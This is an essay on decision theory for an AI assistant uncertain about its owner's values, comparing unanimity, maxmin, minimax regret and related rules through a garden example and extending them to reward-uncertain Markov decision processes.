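Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, call Bewley's case indecisiveness in beliefs. They contrast it with indecisiveness in tastes, where the agent has one probability distribution and a set of utility functions. They find that a partial version of completeness, together with independence and continuity, characterises the two models jointly. Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, allow both kinds of indecision, so the agent compares options using sets of both distributions and utility functions. They start from strict preference, whereas Riella (2015), in *On the representation of incomplete preferences under uncertainty with indecisiveness in tastes*, derives both the model with one distribution and the model with several from weak preference.

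We can tell the two kinds apart by removing all doubt about the facts. Bewley assumes that preferences are complete once the state of the world is known, so his agent's indecision would disappear. The garden assistant already knows what each option will look like and still can't rank A and B, so its indecision is about tastes.

If we treat the two candidates as states of the world, as with the urns, the utility of a playground depends on the state. Choices then can't separate a state's probability from the scale of its utilities, so we can't attribute this indecision to beliefs alone. For example, an assistant with w = 0.4 behaves exactly like one that doubles every score under r2 and sets w = 4/7, because their mean reward functions are multiples of each other. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) shows that this problem is general. Dropping completeness from the standard axioms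 for choice under uncertainty gives a convex set of state-dependent expected utilities, at least one of which splits into a probability and a utility. To make every member of the set split this way, Nau needs a stronger axiom about how preferences carry over from one state to another.

### Complete preferences from the same set

An agent can also use a set of utility functions to rank all its options. In Fabio Maccheroni's model of maxmin under risk, the agent scores each lottery by its lowest expected utility across the set. In the garden example, A and B both score 0, so the agent ranks them as equally good. Adding the hedge raises A's score to 1, and A then ranks above B. Sweetening therefore distinguishes this complete ranking from an incomplete one, even when both use the same candidate set.

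The minimum in Maccheroni's model depends on how the functions are scaled relative to one another. Cautious expected utility avoids this by converting each function's valuation into money. In *Cautious Expected Utility*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2026) assume complete and transitive preferences. They define a lottery's certainty equivalent as the sure prize the agent considers as good as the lottery. Each utility function in the set gives its own certainty equivalent, and the agent values the lottery at the lowest of these.

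For example, consider an even chance of $100 or nothing. If utility equals the amount of money, the lottery is worth a sure $50. If utility is the square root of the amount, the expected utility is 5, so the lottery is worth a sure $25. A cautious agent with both functions in its set uses the lower value, $25, and would take a sure $30 instead. Under unanimity, the lottery and the $30 would be unranked. Doubling either utility function doesn't change its certainty equivalents, so the agent's choice stays the same. However, this method works only if the functions rank sure prizes in the same order. Both functions here rank more money higher, but r1 and r2 rank playgrounds and wild gardens differently even when the outcome is certain.

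Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, give one agent both an objective and a subjective preference ranking. A choice is objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince the agent that it is wrong. The objective ranking is incomplete and follows Bewley's unanimity rule over a set of priors. The subjective ranking is complete and compares minimum expected utilities over the same set. Gilboa and colleagues liken the two to criminal law, where a court acquits unless guilt is proven, and civil law, where it must find for one side.

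Caution leads from the unanimity ranking to the ranking by minimum expected utility. If there is no objective case for taking an uncertain option over a sure one, the cautious agent takes the sure one. An uncertain option is then worth as much as the best sure outcome that it equals or exceeds under every prior, and the utility of that outcome is the option's minimum expected utility. In the garden, C counts as the sure option because it scores 5 under both candidates. Unanimity leaves A and C unranked, so the cautious agent chooses C. But Gilboa and colleagues assume that the agent has a well-defined utility function and knows how to trade off its goals. Applying their argument to uncertain values requires a common scale for r1 and r2, because without one the claim that C scores the same under both would be meaningless.

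### Is a committee the same as an uncertain agent?

The multi-utility theorem suggests that a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function, is equivalent to a single agent with Knightian uncertainty about its utility. If the committee prefers one option to another only when no member objects, its preferences are exactly those the theorem describes, but other voting rules give different results.

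Suppose instead that the committee counts p as at least as good as q whenever at least one member does. Any two options are then comparable. If one member uses r1 and the other uses r2, A and B are equally good, and so are B and A+. But A+ is better than A, so being equally good is no longer transitive.

Hara and colleagues describe a broader family, in which p ≽ q if every coalition in a given list contains a member who finds p at least as good as q. Unanimity is the case where each coalition has one member, and the one-supporter rule is the case with a single coalition. With three members, taking every pair as a coalition gives majority rule. If the members rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB from best to worst, the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of utility functions produces this cycle under unanimity. Hara and colleagues prove that every preference over lotteries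 that satisfies independence has a coalitional representation, even if it is neither complete nor transitive.

A committee's unanimous rankings don't determine which options are its members' favourites. Suppose a third member joins with utility 0.4·r1 + 0.6·r2, whose favourite is C. The unanimous rankings stay the same, because this member finds one option at least as good as another whenever the other two both do. But if the committee shortlists each member's favourite, the new member adds C to the list.

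It also matters whether the members of the set are separate people or possible versions of one agent. A coin toss between A and B has an expected score of 5 under r1 and 4 under r2. In the theorem, C is strictly better than the toss because it is as good under r1 and better under r2. This rule is sensible for two owners, since the first loses nothing and the second gains. But a single agent acting on r1 could choose the toss, which is why Evren compares the theorem to a coalition. He offers a different representation, in which a strictly preferred option scores higher under every function in the set. Each function then corresponds to a way the agent might choose, at least when the agent can also choose any mixture of the available lotteries. To get this representation, Evren replaces the continuity condition with one under which strict preferences survive small changes to the lotteries. The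 preference for C over the toss doesn't survive such a change, because if the coin lands on A 51% of the time, the toss scores 5.1 under r1 and the two options are unranked.

The equivalence also fails if the uncertain agent guards against the worst case. If its current plan is to leave the garden wild, that agent would switch to C because the switch raises its lowest score from 0 to 5. A committee in which every member has a veto would keep the wild garden, because the member for r2 would lose 3 by switching.

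Evidence about values also affects an uncertain agent and a committee differently. If the owner phones to say the garden is for people, an agent unsure between r1 and r2 can drop r2, but a committee member who cares about nature still has a vote.

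## Rules for choosing when the candidate rewards disagree

Unanimity does not rank the playground (A), the wild garden (B) and the half-and-half plan (C) against one another, but the assistant still has to decide what to do with the garden. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for turning a set of candidate rewards into a choice or a shortlist. The rules all start from the same scores, with r1 first, of (10, 0) for A, (0, 8) for B and (5, 5) for C. Unless a narrower range is mentioned, the weight w on r1 can be anything from 0 to 1, and the assistant knows nothing more about it.

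### Five rules

Write V(d, r) for the expected value of option d under candidate r.

- Maximality permits d unless some single option e has V(e, r) > V(d, r) for every candidate r.
- E-admissibility permits d if there is at least one weighting of the candidates under which no option has a higher weighted average than d.
- Maxmin selects the d with the highest value of min V(d, r), the minimum being taken over the candidates.
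- Alpha-maxmin selects the d with the highest value of α·min V(d, r) + (1 − α)·max V(d, r), where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1.
- Minimax regret selects the d whose largest regret is smallest. The regret of d under r is the best value any option achieves under r, minus V(d, r).

If the assistant has a credal set, weighted averages under the permitted distributions take the place of scores under the candidates.

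Maximality and E-admissibility each produce a shortlist, and in the garden both shortlists contain all three options. No option beats another under both r1 and r2, so all three are maximal. A is best when w is above 0.5, B when w is below 0.375, and C in between, so all three are E-admissible. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) proves that an E-admissible option is always maximal. If option e beats option d under every candidate reward, e also has the higher average under every weighting, so d is never best.

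The other rules usually give a single answer. Maxmin again selects C, the only option whose lowest score is above 0. Alpha-maxmin, also known as the Hurwicz criterion, takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases, with weight α on the worst. A scores 10(1 − α), B scores 8(1 − α) and C scores 5 whatever α is. The assistant therefore chooses A, the playground, if α is below one half, and C if α is above it. Hill notes that this rule, unlike maxmin, can accommodate people who lean towards the unknown urn when there are ten colours.

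Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, and planners still use it. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe how Britain's National Grid applies it, under the name "least worst regret", when deciding each year which network projects to start. In the garden the best available score is 10 under r1 and 8 under r2, which gives these regrets:

| Option | Regret under r1 | Regret under r2 | Largest regret |
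|---|---|---|---|
| A: build a playground | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B: leave it wild | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C: do half of each | 5 | 3 | 5 |

C has the lowest maximum regret, so the assistant makes the same choice as under maxmin. The two rules lead to different choices if the assistant may choose at random. A mixture's score under a candidate is the average of its options' scores, weighted by their probabilities, so choosing A (the playground) with probability 0.2 and C (half of each) with probability 0.8 scores 6 under r1 and 4 under r2. The regret is 4 under both, which is lower than C's maximum of 5. Raising the probability of A would increase the regret under r2, and lowering it would increase the regret under r1. Maxmin still selects C, because mixing in A lowers the score under r2 and mixing in B lowers the score under r1.

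### A compromise that no weighting supports

C is a good compromise because it achieves at least half of the best available score under each candidate reward. Suppose the two halves of the garden interfere with each other, so that the only compromise available is C*, which scores (4, 4).

C* is still maximal, because A beats it only under r1 and B beats it only under r2. But it is not E-admissible. For C* to be best, the expected values of A and B, 10w and 8(1 − w), would both have to be at most 4, which requires both w ≤ 0.4 and w ≥ 0.5. Whatever the owner's values are, and however the assistant weighs the possibilities, A or B is better than C*. Yet maxmin selects C* if the assistant can't randomise, since A and B both have a worst score of 0. Anderson and Zachary use a similar example with three scenarios to correct the idea that a minimax rule resembles averaging with equal weights, since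 there may be no weights under which averaging gives the same choice.

If the assistant randomises, building the playground with probability 4/9 and leaving the garden wild with probability 5/9, its expected score is 10 × 4/9 under r1 and 8 × 5/9 under r2. Both equal 40/9, or about 4.44, so the mixture beats C* under each candidate. It is also the maxmin choice, because any other probability of building the playground lowers one of the two scores. Troffaes gives an example with a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%. One option yields 2.35 for certain and is the maxmin choice among the unmixed options. But a mixture of two others, with probabilities 20% and 80%, yields an expected 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

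Once the assistant can mix options freely, maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options, and neither permits C*. Troffaes takes this as a reason to prefer E-admissibility, which excludes such options even without mixing. The argument is stronger when the uncertainty is about one owner's hidden values than when there are two owners. With one owner, the mixture is worth more than C* in expectation whatever those values are, so the case for C* is weak. With two owners, each gains from the mixture in expectation, but after the draw one has the whole garden and the other has nothing, whereas C* gives each of them 4 for certain. E-admissibility would forbid this compromise and permit both extremes, which will seem perverse to anyone who cares about how the garden is finally divided as well as how the chances were shared.

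| Rule | A, B, C unmixed | A, B, C with mixing | A, B, C* unmixed | A, B, C* with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | all | mixtures of C with A or with B | all | mixtures of A and B |
| E-admissibility | all | mixtures of C with A or with B | A, B | mixtures of A and B |
| Maxmin | C | C | C* | 4/9 A + 5/9 B |
| Alpha-maxmin, α < 1/2 | A | A | A | A |
| Minimax regret | C | 0.2 A + 0.8 C | C* | 5/9 A + 4/9 B |

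In the table, "mixtures" includes the unmixed options. Carrying out a mixture raises further questions when the decision takes several steps.

### The prior behind a worst-case choice

When mixing is possible, a maxmin choice always maximises expected value for some prior, even though maxmin seems to need no probabilities over the candidates. In the garden with C*, we can find this prior by calculating the highest expected value a Bayesian could achieve at each w. This is the larger of 10w and 8(1 − w), since C* is never best. As w rises from 0, the value falls along 8(1 − w) until the two expressions are equal, then rises along 10w. They are equal when 18w = 8, so the minimum is 40/9, at w = 4/9. Statisticians call this weighting the least favourable prior because the highest expected value a Bayesian can achieve is lowest there.

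The value of 40/9 is exactly what the maxmin mixture guarantees, and the minimax theorem says that this is no accident. For finitely many candidates, and with mixing allowed, it states that

the maximum over mixtures of the lowest score = the minimum over weightings of the best achievable average.

The left side is never larger than the right, because a mixture's lowest score can't exceed its average score under any weighting, and that average can't exceed the best achievable one. The reverse inequality has a geometric explanation. Each mixture is a point whose x and y coordinates are its scores under r1 and r2, and these points fill a convex shape. If v is the maxmin value, no point in the shape has both scores above v, so a straight line separates the shape from the region where both scores exceed v. The slope of the line gives the weights. In the garden with C*, the line runs through A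 and B and has the equation (4/9)x + (5/9)y = 40/9.

The theorem requires mixing. Without it, maxmin guarantees only 4 in this garden, and no prior supports C* because 4 is less than 40/9. The theorem can also fail when there are infinitely many candidates. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2022) gives an example in which an agent and nature each name a fraction from the list 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the smaller fraction wins. Nature can respond to any fixed mixture with a fraction that is almost certain to be smaller, and the agent can do the same against any fixed prior. Whoever commits first is almost certain to lose, so the two sides of the equation differ. The paper proves that they are equal if the candidates form a compact set and the scores vary continuously with the candidate. The feasible reward sets of inverse reinforcement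 learning meet these conditions when there are finitely many states and actions and the rewards are bounded.

*Teaching decision theory proof strategies using a crowdsourcing problem* (2019) gives a quick way to check a suspected least favourable prior. It uses the theorem that a prior is least favourable if a choice that is best under it does equally well in every state. At w = 4/9 the playground and the wild garden tie, so every mixture of the two is best. One of those mixtures scores 40/9 under both r1 and r2, so 4/9 is least favourable.

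Minimax regret has a prior of the same kind. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) describes maxmin and minimax regret as games in which nature picks a weighting and the agent picks an option. Under minimax regret, nature's payoff rises with the best achievable score and falls with the agent's score. For any given weighting, the agent's best reply is still to maximise expected value. In the original garden, the least favourable weighting under minimax regret is w = 0.5, where the smallest achievable expected regret is highest and A and C tie. Under maxmin, any w from 0.375 to 0.5 is least favourable, and C is best throughout that range.

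A maxmin agent therefore behaves like a Bayesian with an unusual prior. When C* is available, maxmin and minimax regret have the same prior, w = 4/9, but lead to different mixtures, because the prior leaves A and B tied and so doesn't determine how often to choose each. Maxmin chooses A with probability 4/9 to equalise the scores, while minimax regret chooses it with probability 5/9 to equalise the regrets.

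The least favourable prior also depends on the options. Suppose a better design raises the playground's score under r1 from 10 to 20. The two expressions now meet where 20w = 8(1 − w), so the least favourable w drops from 4/9 to 2/7. The assistant has learned nothing new about the owner, yet it now acts as if the owner were less likely to care about use. Soares had this oddity in mind when he objected that a Bayesian would need very odd beliefs to imitate a worst-case rule. Defenders of maxmin can answer that the prior is only a by-product of the calculation and that nobody believes it. Lim and Park take a similar view of what the prior represents, but still use it to check choices that depend on data. They suggest asking whether it would be reasonable to act as if the least favourable prior, updated on the data, described one's uncertainty. If not, the guarantee that supported the choice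 may no longer be persuasive.

### Scores on different scales

All these calculations assumed that a point under r1 is worth as much as a point under r2. The owner's preferences don't establish this, because rescaling or shifting a reward function leaves the preferences it describes unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to temperature, which can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Comparing r1 with r2 is like comparing readings from two thermometers without knowing which scale each uses.

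Suppose we multiply r2 by 10. B now scores (0, 80) and C scores (5, 50), while A still scores (10, 0). Each candidate reward ranks every option and lottery as before, but maxmin now selects A with probability 9/11 and C with probability 2/11, which scores 100/11 (about 9.1) under both rewards. Minimax regret shifts toward B instead. Under r2, A's regret is now 80 and C's is 30, so the rule selects B with probability 5/7 and C with probability 2/7, which gives a regret of 60/7 (about 8.6) under both rewards.

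Maxmin moves towards the playground because r1 now has the smaller numbers and so usually gives the lowest score. Minimax regret moves towards the wild garden because r2 now has the larger numbers, and so the larger shortfalls. If the scale is arbitrary, whether an assistant protects use or nature depends on which cautious rule it follows. The new scale also affects alpha-maxmin. An assistant with α below 6/7 now leaves the garden wild, whereas none would have done so on the old scale.

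Adding a constant to one candidate reward can change a maxmin choice. Adding 10 to every score under r2, for example, makes the worst scores 10 for A, 0 for B and 5 for C, so the assistant builds the playground. Such shifts don't affect regrets, and the essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* points out that they do no harm when an agent maximises a weighted sum, because they change every option's total by the same amount. Maxmin and alpha-maxmin therefore need a common zero and a common unit, while minimax regret needs only the unit.

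Maximality and E-admissibility need neither, as long as every weighting is permitted. Maximality compares options under one candidate at a time, so rescaling r2 doesn't affect it. For E-admissibility, multiplying r2 by 10 changes which weightings support each option, but each still has some weighting that supports it. Once the assistant restricts the weights, both rules depend on how the rewards are scaled. With w between 0.3 and 0.6, both rules allow all three options in the original garden. Multiplying r2 by 10 makes B best throughout that range, so both rules then allow only B.

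### Proposals for a common scale

Philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask how to act without knowing which moral theory is right. Riedener (2019) notes in *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons* that maximising expected choice-worthiness assumes that the strength of reasons can be compared across theories. For instance, it requires judging whether total utilitarianism gives a stronger reason to create new people than a rival theory gives to benefit an existing person. It is unclear what could make such a comparison true.

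One response is to compute the scale from the scores themselves. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* lists five natural methods. The simplest, min-max normalisation, sets each candidate's worst option to 0 and its best to 1. The scores in the garden become (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.5, 0.625) for C. Mean-max normalisation sets the average option to 0 and the best to 1. Variance normalisation gives every candidate the same variance across the options. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends variance normalisation as the method that most plausibly gives every theory, or every person, an equal say.

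In the garden, the choice of normalisation method makes little difference because r1 and r2 already had similar ranges. Maxmin selects A with a probability of about 11% under min-max, 8% under mean-max and 7% under variance normalisation (with each candidate's mean set to 0), and otherwise selects C. All three methods also cancel the factor of 10. Min-max and mean-max normalisation make maxmin and minimax regret the same rule, because they give every candidate's best option a score of 1, so an option's regret is 1 minus its score.

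Another essay, *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, suggests that most of these methods can be read as choosing a unit for each candidate reward. The unit is the amount of its own utility that a player with those values would give up to switch from one fixed outcome to another. For min-max normalisation, the switch is from the worst possible decisions to the best possible ones. This reading makes each method's assumptions easier to see. Min-max normalisation assumes that the difference between the worst and best gardens matters equally under r1 and r2. If one candidate describes an owner who barely cares about gardens and the other an owner who cares passionately, that assumption is false, and the mild preference gets far too much influence.

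The methods also depend on the list of options. Suppose the assistant lists the playground twice, once with a red slide and once with a blue one, and no one cares about the colour. The average score rises from 5 to 6.25 under r1 and falls from 4.33 to 3.25 under r2. Under mean-max normalisation, the probability that the assistant builds a playground rises from 8% to 29%. One could fix a probability distribution over options in advance, so that duplicates share their weight. For mean-max normalisation, this distribution is the random policy that serves as the baseline, but *Best utility normalisation method to date?* says it isn't clear what that policy should be. Jansen and colleagues use a version of min-max normalisation that sets the ends of the scale by the worst and best of all outcomes under consideration, including those that no option can bring about. This avoids the problem with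 duplicates, but someone still has to decide how bad and how good a garden could conceivably be.

Another approach derives the scale from a vote. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) treats moral theories as players who vote on an agent's actions. When players vote tactically, which the paper calls Nash voting, the result can ignore how much is at stake for a theory or miss a compromise. If the players instead choose how to scale and shift their scores, a form of variance normalisation follows under certain assumptions. This gives variance normalisation a second justification, but one based on fair procedure, which fits two owners more naturally than one owner whose preferences might really be strong or weak.

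### Is maxmin too cautious?

The usual complaint about maxmin is that it considers only each option's worst score. Suppose the assistant adds a third candidate, r3, under which the owner wanted to sell the land and any garden is a serious loss. A scores −50 under r3, B scores −50.2 and C scores −50.1. Every option now has its worst score under r3, so maxmin has the assistant build the playground, which gains 0.1 under r3 but gives up 5 under r2. Anderson and Zachary give this kind of case as a reason why planners prefer minimax regret, which still chooses C because the largest regret under r3 is only 0.2.

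They also report a small test of the two rules, with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs drawn at random between 0 and 1. Maxmin gives an average cost of 0.343 and minimax regret gives 0.329. The difference is modest, and measuring it required assigning probabilities to the scenarios, which both rules are meant to avoid.

A defender of maxmin can argue that the problem in the r3 example is the candidate set. If the owner almost certainly didn't want to sell, r3 should not be treated the same as the other candidates. Jansen and colleagues consider it unreasonable to apply plain maxmin when some probabilistic information is available, because doing so willingly ignores that information. The assistant could cap the weight on r3 at 5%, leave the other weights free, and compare the options by their lowest expected value under the cap. That value is −2.5 for A, −2.51 for B and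 about 2.2 for C, so C is again the best option. Anderson and Zachary favour constraints of this kind, which let planners say that an extreme scenario is less likely than a central one without giving either a probability.

Hill discusses a similar reply for the urns. If the bettor's set contains every possible proportion of black balls, maxmin ranks a bet on an urn with one black ball in a hundred above a bet on the unknown urn, which seems absurdly cautious. The reply is that the set, like a Bayesian's prior, need not match the bare evidence, and limiting it to probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 removes the problem. But then the set no longer has a clear meaning. A narrow set could reflect further information or just a greater tolerance for uncertainty, and we can't tell which from the choices alone. The assistant's candidate set would likewise describe partly the owner's possible values and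 partly how bold the assistant is willing to be with someone else's garden.

With two owners, the argument for maxmin is based on fairness rather than caution. People who accept that argument might still reject the rule in extreme cases, where one owner gains very little and the other loses a great deal.

Even with a well-chosen set of candidate rewards, worst-case rules can give different answers depending on whether choices are considered separately or together. Anderson and Zachary describe two identical, independent projects. Each costs 3 in one scenario if it goes ahead, 4 in the other scenario if it doesn't, and nothing otherwise. A planner considering each project separately approves both, since 3 is less than 4. Considered jointly, doing neither has a worst cost of 8, doing both has a worst cost of 6 and doing just one has a worst cost of 4, so the planner approves only one. Minimax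 regret gives the same results, because regrets equal costs in this example. Doing only one project is a hedge, and anyone who thinks hedging is worthwhile will accept the joint answer. They must then explain which choices belong to the same decision, because an assistant looking after many gardens could hedge across all of them or within each.

### Options that nobody chooses

Regret compares an option with the best one available, so the choice can depend on options the agent rejects. Suppose the assistant finds that it could also flood the plot to make a marsh. This option, D, would be superb for wildlife and ruinous for the owner's use of the land, with scores of (−20, 18). The best available score under r2 rises from 8 to 18, and the regrets change accordingly:

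| Option | Regret under r1 | Regret under r2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: build a playground | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| B: leave it wild | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C: do half of each | 5 | 13 | 13 |
| D: flood the plot | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The assistant now leaves the garden wild. The option of flooding the plot changes its choice from C to B, even though it doesn't flood the plot. Allowing mixtures doesn't change this choice, since any mixture has a regret above 10 under one of the candidates. The implied prior also moves, from w = 0.5 to a value between 1/3 and 3/8. Under maxmin, the assistant would still choose C.

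Minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding or removing an option should not change a choice between the others. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a player is indifferent between three actions but chooses one of them once another becomes unavailable. No single preference ranking can describe this player's choices. In another of Anderson and Zachary's examples, minimax regret ranks y above x, z above y, and x above z when only the two options being compared are available.

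They also prove that if an option is strictly best under some candidate, adding a suitable new option can always make it the minimax regret choice. The marsh does this for B. A sports ground scoring (20, −5) does it for A, whose largest regret would then be 10, against 13 for the sports ground, 15 for C and 20 for B. A contractor could therefore get any of the original three options chosen by deciding which extra plan to put on the list. An assistant that draws up its own list can be misled even without a contractor, because its choice will depend on which extravagant plans it happens to include.

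Defenders of minimax regret reply, first, that the dependence has limits. According to *Maximin Safety* (2015), adding an option that is never strictly best can't affect the ranking of the others. Minimax regret therefore rules out the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior version of an option draws people to that option. The marsh changes the choice only because it is by far the best option under r2.

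Another reply is that the marsh option, D, ought to matter. If it is feasible and r2 is right, choosing C forfeits 13 points, and the owner could fairly complain afterwards. This reply is most convincing when the list contains everything the assistant could feasibly do, since nobody can then manipulate the choice by adding to it. But D is also by far the worst option under r1, and it seems strange to measure the other options against a plan the assistant would never adopt.

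*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) shows that maxmin keeps one ranking for all lists of options, but must restrict the independence axiom to mixtures with an option that has the same outcome in every state. For example, A and B both have a worst score of 0, but an even mixture of the two has a worst score of 4, so mixing each of them half and half with B turns a tie into a strict preference. Minimax regret gives up the fixed ranking but keeps the independence axiom, provided that every option on the list is mixed in the same way. A version of this trade-off holds for regret in general. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with at least three options, a rule based on any continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives only if it amounts to maximising expected value under some fixed probabilities.

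One suggested partial remedy is to measure each option's shortfall from the median score instead of the best score. In the garden with D, the median score is 2.5 under r1 and 6.5 under r2. The largest shortfall is 6.5 for A, 2.5 for B, 1.5 for C and 22.5 for D, so C is the choice with or without the marsh. The median still depends on which options are listed, but a single extreme option can't move it far.

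Maxmin becomes menu-dependent if its scale is set by the options on the list. Under min-max normalisation, adding D widens the range of r1 from 10 points to 30 and that of r2 from 8 to 18. C's lowest normalised score falls from 0.5 to 0.28, below B's 0.44, so a maxmin assistant that can't randomise also switches from C to B. Avoiding menu dependence therefore requires fixing the scale without reference to the options on offer.

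### The charge of paralysis

Maximality and E-admissibility avoid many of these troubles by ruling out fewer options. In the garden they permit every option, which doesn't help an assistant that has to act. Even substantial evidence may not help. Suppose the assistant starts with no idea what w is, then learns that it lies between 0.37 and 0.51. Both rules still permit A, B and C, because each is best at some weight in that range. The rules also don't account for how much of the range supports each option, so an option that is best almost everywhere has the same status as one that is best only at the edge.

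Defenders reply that evidence does count when it rules options out. If w lies between 0.40 and 0.45, both lists contain only C. Troffaes counts it as an advantage of these rules that more definite beliefs never lengthen the list, whereas maxmin usually selects one option even in complete ignorance. The assistant can also still act when the list is long. It may pick any permitted option, keep to the existing plan, as under Bewley's inertia, or apply another rule to the shortlist. For instance, using minimax regret to choose among the maximal options gives C in the original garden. This is decisive, but it brings back the scale problem and the dependence on rejected options.

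Whether the assistant may pick arbitrarily depends on why the options are unranked. An undecided owner may have no complaint about any permitted garden. Two owners have good reason to complain if the assistant's arbitrary picks always go against one of them. If a single owner's values are hidden, a random pick could be a serious mistake, and the assistant has reason to look for a finer distinction than the list provides.

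Maximality permits every option when the candidate set contains both a reward function r1 and its negative, because whenever one option beats another under r1, the order is reversed under −r1. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can leave an observer in this position, and watching for longer doesn't help. Under maxmin, the assistant leaves the garden wild, because B's lowest score is 0, while A's is −10 and C's is −5. But B wins only because r1 happens to give it a score of 0. If someone subtracts 5 from every score under r1 and takes the negative of the result as the other candidate, each candidate still describes the same preferences as before, but C now has the highest minimum, at 0. In this case maxmin's answer depends entirely on where someone placed the zero. The assistant would need outside information about the owner's mistakes before any rule could give it better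 guidance.

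## Optimal policies over many steps

The garden assistant chose once, from three plans whose scores fit in a small table. A robot that works in a house acts repeatedly and has too many options to list. With only 10 states and 5 actions, there are nearly ten million policies that fix one action for each state, and infinitely many more that choose actions at random. The same decision rules apply, but it is impossible to score every policy separately.

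In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) study Markov decision processes with an imprecise reward, where the agent knows everything about the process except the reward function, for which it has only a set R of candidates. They assume that R is a bounded polytope, the set of reward functions that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. An inequality might come from an expert ("this reward lies between 2 and 5"), from an owner's answer to a question, or from watching the owner, as in inverse reinforcement learning.

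### The worst case as a linear programme

The occupancy measure f of a policy π gives the discounted amount of time that π spends in each state and action:

f(s, a) = P(s0 = s, a0 = a) + γ·P(s1 = s, a1 = a) + γ²·P(s2 = s, a2 = a) + …

Here P is the probability under π. The entries of f always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The expected value of π is a sum over steps, states and actions, and collecting the terms that share a state and an action gives

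V(π, r) = Σ f(s, a)·r(s, a).

The policy's value is the inner product of f and r, written r·f. It depends on the policy only through f and on the owner's values only through r.

An occupancy measure has to respect the dynamics. The discounted time spent in a state s must equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow from earlier steps:

Σ f(s, a) = β(s) + γ·Σ P(s | s′, a′)·f(s′, a′),

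where β(s) is the chance of starting in s, the first sum runs over the actions a and the second over all pairs (s′, a′). Conversely, any non-negative f that satisfies these equations is the occupancy measure of some policy. In each state s that it visits, that policy takes action a with probability f(s, a) divided by the total time in s. The possible occupancy measures therefore form a polytope, F, and choosing a policy amounts to choosing a point in it.

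With candidates r1, …, rk, the maxmin policy solves this problem:

maximise v, subject to v ≤ ri·f for every i, and f in F.

The objective and constraints are linear, so this is a linear programme, which standard software can solve even when it is large. Adding weighted averages of the candidates to the set does not change the solution, because an average of several values is never below the lowest of them.

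A polytope can have far too many corners to list as candidates, but the programme can use the inequalities directly. If R is the set of all r with Ar ≤ b, then by linear programming duality the lowest value of r·f over R equals the highest value of −b·y over all y ≥ 0 with Aᵀy = −f. Maximising over f and y together gives a single linear programme, whose size depends on the number of inequalities, not corners.

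For example, suppose a robot can either tidy a house or guard it at each step, and its situation never changes. Under r1, tidying earns 1 and guarding earns 0, while r2 reverses these rewards. With γ = 0.9, the occupancy measure consists of the discounted time spent tidying, x, and the discounted time spent guarding, 10 − x. The policy's value is x under r1 and 10 − x under r2.

| Policy | Value under r1 | Value under r2 | Worst value |
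|---|---|---|---|
| Always tidy | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate, starting with tidying | 5.26 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| Toss a fair coin at each step | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The alternating robot tidies at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, which gives a total of 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + … = 1/0.19, or about 5.26. The linear programme maximises v subject to v ≤ x and v ≤ 10 − x, so the highest worst-case value is 5, reached at x = 5.

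### Why the best policy may have to randomise

A robot with one reward function never needs to randomise. Its value r·f is linear in f, so some corner of F maximises it, and each corner corresponds to a policy that fixes one action for each state. A maxmin robot can do better by randomising, because it maximises the lowest of several linear functions, and that minimum can peak between corners. In the example, F is the line segment from (10, 0) to (0, 10), and the worst value is 0 at both ends and 5 at the midpoint.

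The robot doesn't need to randomise much. Counting the constraints in the linear programme shows that, with k candidates, some maxmin policy uses one action in each state plus at most k − 1 extra actions in total. With two candidates, the robot has to randomise in at most one state, between two actions, however large the house is.

A robot that keeps track of time can sometimes do without coin tosses. If it tidies for six steps, guards for five, tidies once more and then guards for good, its values are 4.9994 under r1 and 5.0006 under r2. This works because a high γ lets the robot make up later for what it neglects now. With γ = 0.4, the first step counts for 1 and all later steps combined count for only 0.67. The robot therefore gets at most 0.67 under the candidate that rewards the task it neglects first, while tossing a coin at each step guarantees an expected value of 0.83 under either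 candidate.

The robot could also toss a single coin at the start and then either tidy or guard forever. This has the same occupancy measure as tossing at every step, so its worst expected value is also 5. But under r1 the single toss returns either 10 or 0, whereas the return from tossing at every step has a standard deviation of only about 1.15. The two policies are tied under the maxmin rule applied to expected values, but the difference might matter to an owner, because the single toss carries a half chance that the house is never guarded.

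### Linked and independent rewards

The robot benefits from hedging because r1 and r2 link the two rewards, so that guarding is worth a lot whenever tidying is worth little. Many models of uncertain rewards drop such links and give each state and action its own interval, allowing any combination of values within the intervals. Since f is never negative, r·f is then lowest when every reward is at its lower bound. A maxmin agent can therefore replace the candidate set with the reward function made up of those lower bounds and solve an ordinary decision problem, for which a deterministic policy is optimal.

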